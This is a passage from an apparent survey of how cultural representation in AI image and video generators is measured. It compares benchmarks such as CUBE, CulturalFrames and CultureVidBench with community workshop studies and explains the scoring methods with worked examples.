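Kannen and colleagues conclude that the models do worse on the Global South, and name Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. The scores only partly support this. Imagen 2 averaged 3.3 for India and 3.1 for Italy, and its average for Japan (2.5) was about the same as for Nigeria (2.4). Stable Diffusion XL's lowest average was for Japan. Differences between raters may partly explain this, since people rated only pictures of their own country. Japanese raters also gave Imagen 2 an average of just 2.0 for realism, which takes no special knowledge of Japan to judge. A country's score therefore depends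 both on how well the model draws and on how strict the raters are. Showing a few of the same pictures to raters in every country would have helped to separate the two.

CULTDIFF's country rankings could also reflect differences between raters. Raters saw one generated picture beside three real photographs and rated how similar they were. Bayramli and colleagues report that countries with plenty of online data, such as the United States and South Korea, mostly ranked in the top half, and Azerbaijan and Ethiopia mostly in the bottom half. But China, which they also count as well represented, came last in four of the nine rankings (three kinds of artefact for each of three models), and Azerbaijan came first in one. Each country had only three raters, so one strict rater could move a country several places. The team recruited raters for Ethiopia and four other countries through universities,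 and for China and the remaining four through Prolific, a paid-survey website.

### Diversity and the Vendi score

CUBE measures diversity as the range of things a model draws when the prompt names only a category, as in "Image of tourist landmarks". Kannen and colleagues generated eight pictures at a time, matched each one to the most similar entry on their long list, and assigned it that entry's country and continent. They then calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains.

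For N pictures, the calculation starts with an N × N table of how similar each pair is, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The table's eigenvalues, divided by their sum, give N numbers λ that add up to 1. In the standard version, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose two pictures count as identical if they come from the same country and as completely different if they don't. The non-zero λs are then the countries' shares of the pictures. The table shows the calculation for four invented pictures of a dish.

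| Origin of the four pictures | Shares | Vendi score | Score divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Italian | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Three Italian, one Japanese | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| Two Italian, one Japanese, one Indian | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Four different countries | 0.25 each | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The eigenvalues matter when pictures are partly similar. If two pictures from the same continent count as half alike, a Japanese and an Indian picture have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and together count as 1.75 distinct pictures. A Japanese and a Brazilian picture would count as 2.

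Scores were divided by eight, the number of pictures in each set, so the lowest possible score was 0.125. Imagen 2's food pictures scored 0.59 by country, equivalent to nearly five equally common countries per set. Stable Diffusion XL's art pictures scored only 0.14 by continent, which means that nearly every set showed art from a single continent.

Kannen and colleagues then multiplied these figures by the pictures' average quality, as scored by HPS v2, a model trained on people's preferences between images. They report that even the best results were far from the maximum of 1. Most of that shortfall comes from the quality scores, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.34. When each distinct dish counted separately, Imagen 2's food pictures scored 0.91 for diversity, but multiplying by a quality score of 0.27 reduced this to 0.24. The unweighted figures are the better guide to how varied the pictures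 were.

### Adding information step by step

Rege and colleagues measured how much detail a prompt needs before an image model draws a cultural item correctly. One item was banku, a soft ball of dough from Ghana that they class as a dumpling. An image model given only the word "banku" drew a bank. When they added that banku came from Ghana, the model drew a man. It drew food only when they also added that banku was a type of dumpling, and even then a Ghanaian would see a generic dumpling, not banku.

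They turned this into a score by generating two sets of pictures, one from the name alone ("banku") and one from the category alone ("dumpling"), and measuring how similar the two sets looked. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. The next step was to add the category to the name and measure the gain:

gain = similarity(name + category, category) − similarity(name, category)

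If "banku, a dumpling" raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.80, the gain would be 0.31. A large gain suggests that the model had learned little about what the name refers to, while a small gain suggests that it had learned enough to recognize it.

The method is easy to apply because it needs no photographs of real banku, which may be hard to find. But it compares a model's pictures only with other pictures by the same model, so a model that drew every dumpling as the same steamed bun would get an excellent score for banku. The method can detect when a model draws a building instead of a food, but not when it draws different foods alike.

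Human ratings in CuRe show that general progress in image models has improved cultural accuracy only slightly. Three people from each country rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to find the pictured item in their country. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) averaged 2.72, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) averaged 2.99. On Image Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two pictures, the newer model's rating implies it would win about 93% of contests against the older one.

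### Stated and unstated expectations

A picture of a Hindu wedding can show a bride and groom exchanging vows, as the prompt requested, but leave out the sacred fire. For CulturalFrames, Nayak and colleagues asked three people from the relevant country to judge how well each picture matched both the prompt and what a local person would expect even if the prompt didn't mention it. GPT-Image had the highest average score, 0.85 out of 1, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1 (0.63).

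Raters found some fault in 44% of cases. Nayak and colleagues report failure rates of 68% for details stated in the prompt and 49% for unstated ones, but these are shares of the faulty cases, and some pictures failed on both. As shares of all ratings, the rates are about 30% and 22%. It is surprising that the stated details went wrong more often, since they should be easier to get right.

The types of faults raters reported varied by country. In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned details stated in the prompt. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about unstated details, such as missing rituals or the wrong setting. A Western default would help explain this, because a model that draws a Canadian living room unless told otherwise will often get the unstated details right for Canada. This explanation fits Brazil less well.

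Imagen 3 refused 290 of the 983 prompts, mostly because of rules about depicting children. The team compared the models only on prompts for which all four produced an image, so the comparison leaves out many scenes of family life.

### Repeated editing

Seo and colleagues tested whether repeated editing makes a generated picture more culturally accurate. They gave five open image editors the same instruction five times in a row, such as to change the picture to represent a traditional snack in Korea. Seventeen people with close knowledge of the six countries covered rated the results. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, rose by an average of 0.7%. The human score fell sharply for four of the five editors, often from about 4 out of 5 to below 2. For the fifth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell by only about 3%.

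Seo and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of cultural accuracy. But their human score averages ratings for cultural representation and image quality, and repeated edits can damage any picture. American pictures lost about 54% of their score, Nigerian ones about 55%, and Kenyan ones 17%. An automatic score for beauty, which doesn't measure culture, had a correlation of 0.78 with the human score, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. The experiment is good evidence that CLIPScore misses damage people can see, but weak evidence that the damage was cultural.

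The team also tested two image-editing models by prompting them to turn a picture into another country's style. The models often changed the colours or added a few props but left the clothes and buildings mostly unchanged. Pictures turned into an American style stayed photographic, while those for other countries often became drawings or paintings. The paper gives examples but no counts.

In the same study, the default pictures, from prompts that named no country, were closest to the American ones, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of pictures. But the Chinese and Korean pictures were just as close to each other, and the study, like the one by Bianchi and colleagues, had no European set for comparison.

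### Video

Some customs are hard to judge from a still picture. A namaste, for example, involves folding the hands and bowing in a particular order. Two benchmarks from 2026 test video models.

*CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapted the CulturalFrames prompts for video and divided each scene into identity (who appears), behaviour (what they do) and context (where they are). Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions about each part, and Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and video, answered them from the generated video. None of the three video generators tested scored above 52.1% on the behaviour questions. The best score on the context questions was 69.3%.

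The team also asked 45 people in nine countries to rank the three models' videos by cultural faithfulness. The table compares their rankings with CultureScore and with VideoScore, an existing automatic measure of general video quality.

| Model | VideoScore | CultureScore | Average rank from local people (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 3.36 | 51.4% | 2.39 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.72 | 56.8% | 1.94 |
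| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.78 | 51.0% | 1.66 |

LTX-2 had the best VideoScore by a wide margin, but local viewers ranked it last for faithfulness. CultureScore didn't match their ranking either, because their favourite, Veo 3.1 Fast, came last on it. The human test covered only 27 prompts, and three models are too few to establish a general relationship between the scores and human rankings. Some of the questions may also have been poor, since Japanese raters considered only 44% of the behaviour questions relevant.

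Rani and colleagues also removed the country from prompts, so that "Indian women greeting people with Namaste" became "Women greeting people with Namaste". They report that LTX-2's context score fell by 36 points, but they were comparing against much longer prompts that described the whole scene. Compared with the original short prompts, LTX-2's scores fell by only about 6 points on average across the three parts. The smaller figure is the fairer estimate of how much the model relies on the country's name.

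*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 prompts from 12 countries. Human raters and Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed the videos, giving separate scores for cultural content, visual quality, on-screen text and sound. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, for whether the right cultural elements appeared, and the human raters' scores for visual quality.

| Model | Cultural elements, people | Cultural elements, Gemini | Visual quality, people |
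|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos Predict 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

In this study, the better-looking models were mostly also more faithful, so the reversal in the CultureScore study isn't a general rule. LTX is the exception in both studies. LTX-2.3, a later version, scored close to Wan 2.2 on visual quality but ranked last on cultural elements. Human raters in both studies also put Veo 3.1 Fast ahead of Wan 2.2, which is a reason to trust the raters over CultureScore when comparing those two models.

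All seven models rendered text poorly, and the highest human rating for text on signs and banners was 0.43. Han and colleagues also found that the models had more trouble with rituals and social customs than with objects, and did worse on regions with less data.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

CultureVidBench provides the most encouraging evidence for automatic scoring. Gemini ranked the seven models in almost the same order as people did, swapping only Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo. But its scores were 0.10 to 0.18 higher. It gave Veo 0.92, which could suggest the problem was nearly solved, while people gave it 0.77. Ranking seven models of very different quality is also much easier than judging a single picture.

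Automatic scores agree only weakly with people's ratings of single pictures. Nayak and colleagues compared several such scores with people's ratings of how well a picture met the prompt's stated and unstated expectations. The best of these, UnifiedReward, reached a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. VIEScore, which has GPT-4o mark the picture and explain the mark, reached 0.30. Its explanations seldom matched the raters' reasons, averaging 2.19 out of 5 for overlap. Giving GPT-4o the raters' instructions raised the correlation only to 0.32.

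Human raters didn't agree much with each other either. The correlation between them was 0.38, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32. Automatic scores still have plenty of room to improve, even though UnifiedReward's correlation with the raters is almost as high as that. Individual tastes lower the agreement between any two raters. If those tastes are independent, a scorer that captured only what the raters share would have a correlation of about 0.62 with each one, the square root of 0.38.

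The results in CuRe suggest that software is better at measuring whether a generated picture looks like real photographs than whether it shows something found in a particular country. Scores from comparing generated pictures with real photographs had correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 with people's ratings of how alike they looked, but only 0.17 to 0.27 with people's ratings of whether the thing could be found in their country. No automatic score that Rege and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.28 with the second set of ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes justified its scores with invented details or credited the wrong culture. For example, it gave a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, credit for looking Chinese.

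In CuRe, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, had almost no correlation with human ratings (between −0.02 and 0.05). Kannen and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between diversity and faithfulness (0.016). A model can draw a wide variety of landmarks and get all of them wrong, so the weak correlation isn't a fault in the score, but it does mean that diversity can't substitute for accuracy.

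Shared training data could also distort the scores. Rege and colleagues suspect that versions of CLIP also trained on LAION inflate the scores of Stable Diffusion models. Their results don't settle the question, since Stable Diffusion models also came out ahead with scorers trained on other data.

Where raters live can affect their scores, however many raters there are. In CulturalFrames, raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including image quality. The pictures may have been worse, or the raters may have been stricter, as in CUBE. An automatic score trained mainly on one region's preferences would apply that region's standards everywhere. Nayak and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of raters may explain why HPS v2, the quality measure in CUBE, did poorly on the CulturalFrames pictures.

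### When a high score rewards a stereotype

A benchmark of named artefacts can miss stereotyping, since a model that dressed everyone in Japan in a kimono could still get full marks for "kimono". CUBE's 1,000 prompts and CULTDIFF would not reveal this problem, because they don't test what an office worker in Osaka wears. CulturalFrames includes everyday scenes, but uses one picture per model for each prompt. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that raters can't easily recognise a stereotype without seeing the same feature repeated across several pictures.

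The standard of comparison can also favour stereotypes. CULTDIFF takes its reference photographs from a Bing image search, and a search for a country's traditional clothing probably finds more festivals and studio portraits than people at work. A generated picture would then score well for resembling those festival scenes and portraits. CultureScore can treat a family sitting around a cloth on the floor as the faithful setting, so a picture of a family at a dining table could lose marks. Rani and colleagues themselves warn that judging identity by visible markers such as clothing may reinforce stereotypes, and that training models to raise the score could make them superficial.

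In CulturalFrames, people flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of each model's images, but these flags correlated only weakly with their overall scores (−0.21). Raters in six of the ten countries found the two commercial models more stereotypical than the open ones, although one of them, GPT-Image, had the highest overall score. A developer relying on human ratings could therefore raise a model's overall score while its images became more stereotyped. The preference for traditional dress that Alsudais found in CLIP and GPT-4.1 mini would also push automatic scores towards stereotyped images.

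Some critics doubt that any checklist can capture culture. Benchmark builders could keep using scores but report stereotypes separately, as Nayak and colleagues do, and include modern subjects as well as traditional ones, as Seo and colleagues do. They could also have raters judge several pictures from each prompt together.

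## Community studies: people judging images of their own culture

In most benchmarks, the human raters come from the country shown in the image, but researchers choose the subjects and write the questions. In community-based evaluations, members of the culture also help decide what makes an image good, and often what the model should draw. The discussions take hours of each participant's time, so most of these studies have a few dozen participants. Participants' explanations tend to be more useful than their scores.

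### Focus groups in South Asia

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues set the pattern for these studies in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023). They recruited 36 participants: 15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and the other ten knew the culture from living in it. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. Between the meetings, participants suggested prompts, which the researchers turned into a set of 120 and ran through DALL·E, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Parti. At the second meeting, each person reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

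Some images did not show the subject at all. The models could imitate Monet but not Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter. The prompt "Heer Ranjha", the title of a Punjabi love story about a rural couple, produced a lone man who looked like a northern Indian monarch.

Participants also noticed that the prompt "a photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, a default that an ordinary audit could have caught. But Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants also saw a regional default, with India standing for all of South Asia. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which celebrates Bengali, had Hindi lettering. Within India, the pictures leaned towards the north and the upper castes.

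The remaining complaints concerned stereotypes, especially of poverty. A participant who knew Peshawar for its markets, frescoes and old woodwork got an image of a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Another, a Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), pointed out that the pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations.

The study by Qadri and colleagues is good evidence that such failures occur, but it doesn't show how often. Thirty-six people each reviewed four or five of the 120 prompts, which is at most 180 reviews, or 1.5 per prompt. The researchers also chose which pictures to show, and reworded prompts that might fail for reasons unrelated to culture, such as "A day in Lahore", which could simply produce daylight. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers suspect that most were urban and upper-class. They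 explicitly don't present the study as a test of any model.

The 2024 study by Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues took a similar community-centred approach to images of India. Kiden and colleagues borrowed some of its terms, including "exoticism".

### The case for thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of generated images are "thin" because they can check what is in a picture but not what it means to the people it shows. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description records that one eye closed, while a thick one explains whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of somebody else's wink.

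The researchers held workshops of about four hours with 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Before the workshops, each participant wrote prompts about their own life and commented alone on the resulting pictures. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". They sorted the participants' judgements into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example from the workshops |
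|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real thing look as it should? | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something absent that people would expect? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Is it right for this particular group? | Saris looked northern Indian rather than Marathi |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
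| Connotation | What does the picture suggest? | Every man in the Pakistani pictures had a beard |

Most benchmarks focus on the first of these, although Nayak and colleagues' question about unstated expectations covers some of the others. Software could easily count beards or look for boats, but it is harder to know that either one matters, and the participants supplied that knowledge.

Members of the same culture often wanted different things from the images. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant thought pictures of women should show traditional clothes because only a small minority dress otherwise. Another replied that every picture showed the same thing, and that one in four could show a modern woman. A third wanted stray cats and electricity poles in pictures of cities, but expected ambassadors to prefer them removed.

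People's judgments also depended on context. A woman from Kashmir explained that a headscarf may add variety to pictures of a Western city, but where she lives most people are Muslim, so variety would mean showing Muslim women without headscarves and women who aren't Muslim. An Indian participant said she would wear the clothes shown in one picture when in her village, but not in the city. Some people couldn't explain their objections and said only that a picture had "a vibe".

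Qadri and colleagues conclude that representation is open to interpretation and argument, so an evaluator can't determine it from the image alone. They still see a use for thin tests, which suit questions such as whether the Lotus Tower has the right shape. Their workshops are convincing evidence that people judge pictures by more than accuracy, but the case for using the discussions as an evaluation method is weaker, because the researchers didn't check whether a second group from the same country would reach similar conclusions.

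### Workshops that rejected a checklist

Kiden and colleagues originally planned to build a benchmark from the cultural proxies in their literature review. In March and April 2025, they held three online workshops with 34 people from countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico, Myanmar and Switzerland. The participants made pictures with Gemini and discussed how to score the results. They also added many proxies that earlier researchers had left out, such as hairstyles, tribal marks, the way people walk, and whether they kneel or bow to greet someone.

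But Kiden and colleagues dropped the benchmark after several participants, particularly those who worked in cultural studies, objected to turning the list into a universal test. They argued that a score depends on the picture's purpose and on who is judging it. One exercise compared pictures for a history book with pictures for a fantasy novel, which don't need the same accuracy. Others worried that developers could score well on whatever was easy to count while the pictures still felt wrong to the people in them.

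The groups also disagreed about particular pictures. Gemini drew "children engaging with technology" in something like a museum, but put children "in a Congolese village" in orderly rows. A South African participant thought the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant found the children "very regimented" and was reminded of photographs from aid organisations.

Some people could not get a recognisable picture at all. A participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform and never got faces that looked Rohingya. Another suggestion was that a model should tell the user when it has too little information to draw something, such as the Somali flatbread canjeero, instead of drawing Indian chapati or Ethiopian injera.

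The participants also wanted communities to be involved before and after a model's release, and to keep control of any cultural material they provided. But the group was unusual, since 29 of the 34 described themselves as experts and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. People who study culture for a living may be more suspicious of checklists than someone who just wants a decent picture of their street.

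### Six steps and 312 pictures

In place of the benchmark, Kiden and colleagues developed a procedure that combines ratings with discussion:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about who they are, including their culture and age.
2. The group agrees on the exact prompts.
3. Before seeing any pictures, each evaluator writes down what they should and shouldn't contain.
4. The group generates at least three pictures from each prompt.
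5. Each evaluator rates every picture and explains the ratings.
6. The evaluators discuss the results together.

The third step makes people's expectations visible, so that others can question them. It may also lead evaluators to look for the stereotypes they have just written down.

The researchers tried the procedure on Gemini with 13 prompts for each of eight countries: Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They generated three pictures per prompt, 312 in total. For each country, a research team member from that country and about two outside evaluators rated the 39 pictures. Of the 16 outside evaluators, 13 were women.

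The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, and considered about half of those demeaning. Pictures of birthday parties got the worst ratings. The Irish ones had leprechaun hats and shamrocks, which are associated with St Patrick's Day. Mexican evaluators recognised decorations from *Coco*, a Pixar film about the Day of the Dead. Evaluators found only 15% of the breakfast pictures demeaning.

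Ugandan evaluators judged 60% of the pictures of their country demeaning, the highest figure in the study. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning, partly because the stereotypes were more flattering. Gemini drew Uganda as rural and poor, with thatched huts, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Its pictures of Switzerland showed an idealised country much like the one in Swiss tourist advertising. The Swiss evaluators also felt that their country had a good deal of control over how others see it, which makes stereotypes easier to accept.

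This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't divide neatly between poor and rich countries. The Nigerian evaluators found only 3% of their pictures demeaning, though with 39 pictures per country, a single picture changes the result by 2.6 percentage points. Two of the three Nigerian evaluators were men, and neither objected to a portrait that the woman called demeaning. She was also the only one who still lived in Nigeria. If another woman had replaced one of the men, the Nigerian figure might have been much higher.

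The evaluators often disagreed about which pictures were demeaning. Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.19 in Ireland, 0.18 in Mexico, 0.09 in Uganda, 0.05 in Kazakhstan, 0.00 in Nigeria and −0.22 in South Korea. The Nigerian value isn't very informative, because alpha can be close to zero when nearly every answer is "no". The Ugandan value matters more, because the evaluators there agreed that Gemini often demeaned their country but not on which pictures did so. If 60% of their answers were "yes", an alpha of 0.09 means that two evaluators would disagree about roughly 44% of the pictures.

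This can be hard to see in averages across all seven questions. The Swiss average was 0.29, but it was 0.01 without the automatic perfect scores for stereotypes and demeaning content.

The discussions explained some of the disagreements. In South Korea, only the youngest evaluator objected to faces with double eyelids, a feature tied to the country's strict standards of beauty. The Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar ages, had higher internal agreement than the others. Researchers could therefore raise alpha by recruiting people who resemble each other, but they would learn less about the country.

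The discussions also showed where the ratings were misleading. Irish evaluators reported fairly positive feelings about the family pictures because the constant pints of Guinness had made them laugh, but in conversation they described the pints as a series of small insults.

Gemini sometimes gave different users suspiciously similar pictures within a short time, possibly because it reused earlier work to save computation. The three pictures from each prompt may therefore show less variety than the model could produce. The study also used only English prompts. It is a useful trial of a procedure, but three people per country are too few to show how Ugandans or Nigerians in general see Gemini's pictures.

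### Turning workshops into rubrics

Three projects from 2026 tried to apply community judgements to far more pictures than a workshop can discuss. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply scoring rules drawn from community discussions. The researchers held hour-long workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects that mattered to it, and the researchers turned the discussions into lists of yes-or-no criteria. A picture had to meet all of them to pass.

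The participants had knowledge that was missing from GPT-4o's output. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for a braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences that no reference photograph could settle. Real notetakers may have ordinary or braille keyboards, but blind participants wanted pictures to show braille ones to promote tactile reading.

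The researchers then generated 50 pictures of each object with five image models. A member of the team applied the rubrics by hand, and GPT-4o applied them automatically. The last column of the table, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the team member.

| Object | Passed by the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
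|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (a board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (a drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was 78% to 88%, but so few pictures passed that a judge rejecting every one would also have scored high. GPT-4o clearly beat that baseline only for guide canes. It passed 17% of the racing boats, although none met the rubric. It was reliable on simple features, such as whether a cane was white (98% agreement), but not on whether braille dots formed a real character (39%). GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may do better.

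The comparison also doesn't show whether GPT-4o agreed with the participants, because a researcher supplied the labels. The rubrics matched the majority of participants on over 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers had used these same pictures to write the rubrics. Participants disagreed with each other on 33% of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues left out the most disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. They acknowledge that this could favour the dominant view within a community.

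### Collecting failures from hundreds of students

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India), avoiding the largest cities. After training sessions, students spent up to 12 weeks on red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. They wrote prompts in any language they liked, saw 12 pictures from several models for each prompt, and submitted the ones they considered harmful. Lecturers checked the submissions. This produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures from at least 524 students. The exact number of students is unknown because many of the Mangalore records have no student ID.

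Many of the failures would be hard for someone outside the culture to predict. The prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery" produced a white man operating on a sheep, though the Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana. The Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena. An Indian child meant to be greeting an elder respectfully shook hands instead of touching the elder's feet. A Ghanaian student objected to an image of a man waving with his left hand, which is rude in Ghana.

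Other submissions raise a different problem because the student had asked for the offending scene. A model that draws a Hindu man eating beef when asked has followed its instructions, and people in the same town may disagree about whether the rules should require it to refuse. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do in such cases.

The collection is strong evidence of the variety of failures, but it can't provide a failure rate because students submitted only the pictures they objected to. Despite local recruitment, a smaller share of prompts had a cultural reference (58%) than in an earlier online contest whose participants were mostly in North America (74%). But the students' references covered more areas of life, with more about food, ritual and social customs, while contest participants relied heavily on art.

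Automatic safety classifiers agreed poorly with the students' judgements. This is to be expected if developers built them to detect nudity and violence rather than gestures such as a left-handed wave. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to sort the students' comments into themes, and warn that it may have missed non-Western ones.

The participants were young, educated and probably more used to Western media than their neighbours. Some found the work unpleasant, and about 39% of the students in Phagwara used a counsellor paid for by the project.

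### Training a scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a more ambitious form of automation, in which each community has its own model trained to rate images. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one in Kenya for people with impaired vision, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. Each organisation collected 400 photographs showing its members as they wished to be seen. One person from each, the community lead, then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5. Each lead was meant to rate 300 pictures, but one rated fewer. The researchers used these ratings to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a small model that handles text and images.

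They tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community and measured agreement between the scorer and the lead with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank every pair of pictures. Tau is 1 if the judges always agree on which picture is better and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.22 for the Kenyan group with impaired vision, 0.35 for the other Kenyan group and 0.50 for the American one. Leaving ties aside, the scorer and the lead put about 61%, 68% and 75% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

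Training clearly helped, since the untrained model scored about zero. The advantage over existing tools is less certain. LLaVAScore, which the researchers treat as the strongest existing tool, scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, and none of the three differences between it and the trained scorers is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract's claim that the scorers do "significantly better" than widely used metrics is therefore too strong.

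The scorers were more useful as filters. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2, while the trained scorers let through 20% to 50%. The trained scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good pictures. The researchers had removed the most offensive pictures beforehand to protect the leads, so it is unknown how the scorers would handle those.

Relying on one lead avoids disagreement between raters but gives one person the final decision. The lead for the Kenyan group with impaired vision had some claim to speak for others, having helped consult more than 50 members. When the lead rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect). An automatic scorer can't be expected to match a person's ratings much better than that person matches their own earlier ones.

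### What benchmarks and community studies can settle

Benchmarks are useful for comparison because they give every model the same prompts and scoring rule, so a developer can find out whether this year's version draws Kampala better than last year's. Neither of the South Asian studies was designed to make that comparison, and Kiden and colleagues tested only Gemini. Workshop findings also depend on who attends and what they discuss. If another group reaches a different conclusion, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from a change in the model or from the change in participants.

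Supporters of thick evaluation reply that a precise comparison is little help if it measures the wrong thing. Somebody has to decide what a benchmark rewards, and readers can't see that decision in the final score. Averaging can also hide problems that only a few people notice. In the 2023 focus groups, the criticism of the Dalit pictures came from a Dalit academic. If nine other Indians had rated the same pictures as accurate, the average would have obscured her objection.

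Low agreement between raters is a problem in both studies. The alphas in Kiden's study are poor, but Nayak and colleagues got only 0.32 with a benchmark that had many more ratings. Adding raters would make the average steadier but would not make people agree about what is demeaning. It would also show whether disagreement follows age, sex, class or living abroad, which three people per country cannot show.

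A few researchers interpret a small set of pictures themselves instead of using panels of raters. De Almeida and Rafael, for example, interpreted their pictures of religious people through the theory of data colonialism, which compares the extraction of people's data with colonial extraction of land and resources. This approach can connect a picture to a long history that raters might not mention, but it produces the hardest kind of evidence to check, because another critic could interpret the same pictures differently.

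Much of the dispute goes away when the question is specific enough. A benchmark can test whether the Lotus Tower has the right shape, but it can't settle whether Pakistani women should appear in traditional dress, because Pakistanis disagree about it and scoring the images would mean picking a side. Many complaints fall between these two cases. Ugandans had to point out that thatched huts in Kampala were insulting, but after that anyone could count the huts in a thousand pictures and repeat the count when the model changed. Johnson and colleagues came closest to working this way, although they didn't check whether a new group of participants agreed with the finished rubrics.

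## Language models compared with surveys of human values

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family, work and politics, with more than 1,000 respondents per country in its latest round. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and measure how far its answers are from each country's average. The survey's large samples avoid one weakness of the community studies of images, in which three people sometimes represented a whole country. But a model has no upbringing or religion to report on, so it is less clear what its answers measure.

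### A worked example

The following example uses two survey questions, three countries and invented figures. One question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The other asks how proud respondents are of their nationality, from 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud). A researcher asks a model both questions in several wordings and averages its answers.

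The scales have different lengths, so the researcher standardises each answer by subtracting the three countries' average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The question about God has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and the question about pride has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| | God | Pride | Standardised answers | Distance from the model |
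|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 2.0 | −1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Country B | 6 | 2.4 | 0, 1 | 1.12 |
| Country C | 9 | 1.6 | 1, −1 | 2.50 |
| The model | 3 | 2.2 | −1, 0.5 | |

The distance is the length of the straight line between two points on a graph. The model's answers differ from Country C's by 2 on the question about God and by 1.5 on the question about pride, so the distance is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.50. The model's answers are most like Country A's.

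### The Inglehart–Welzel map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared answers from five OpenAI models with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart collected the human answers between 2005 and 2022. A later version of the study added GPT-4o, from May 2024.

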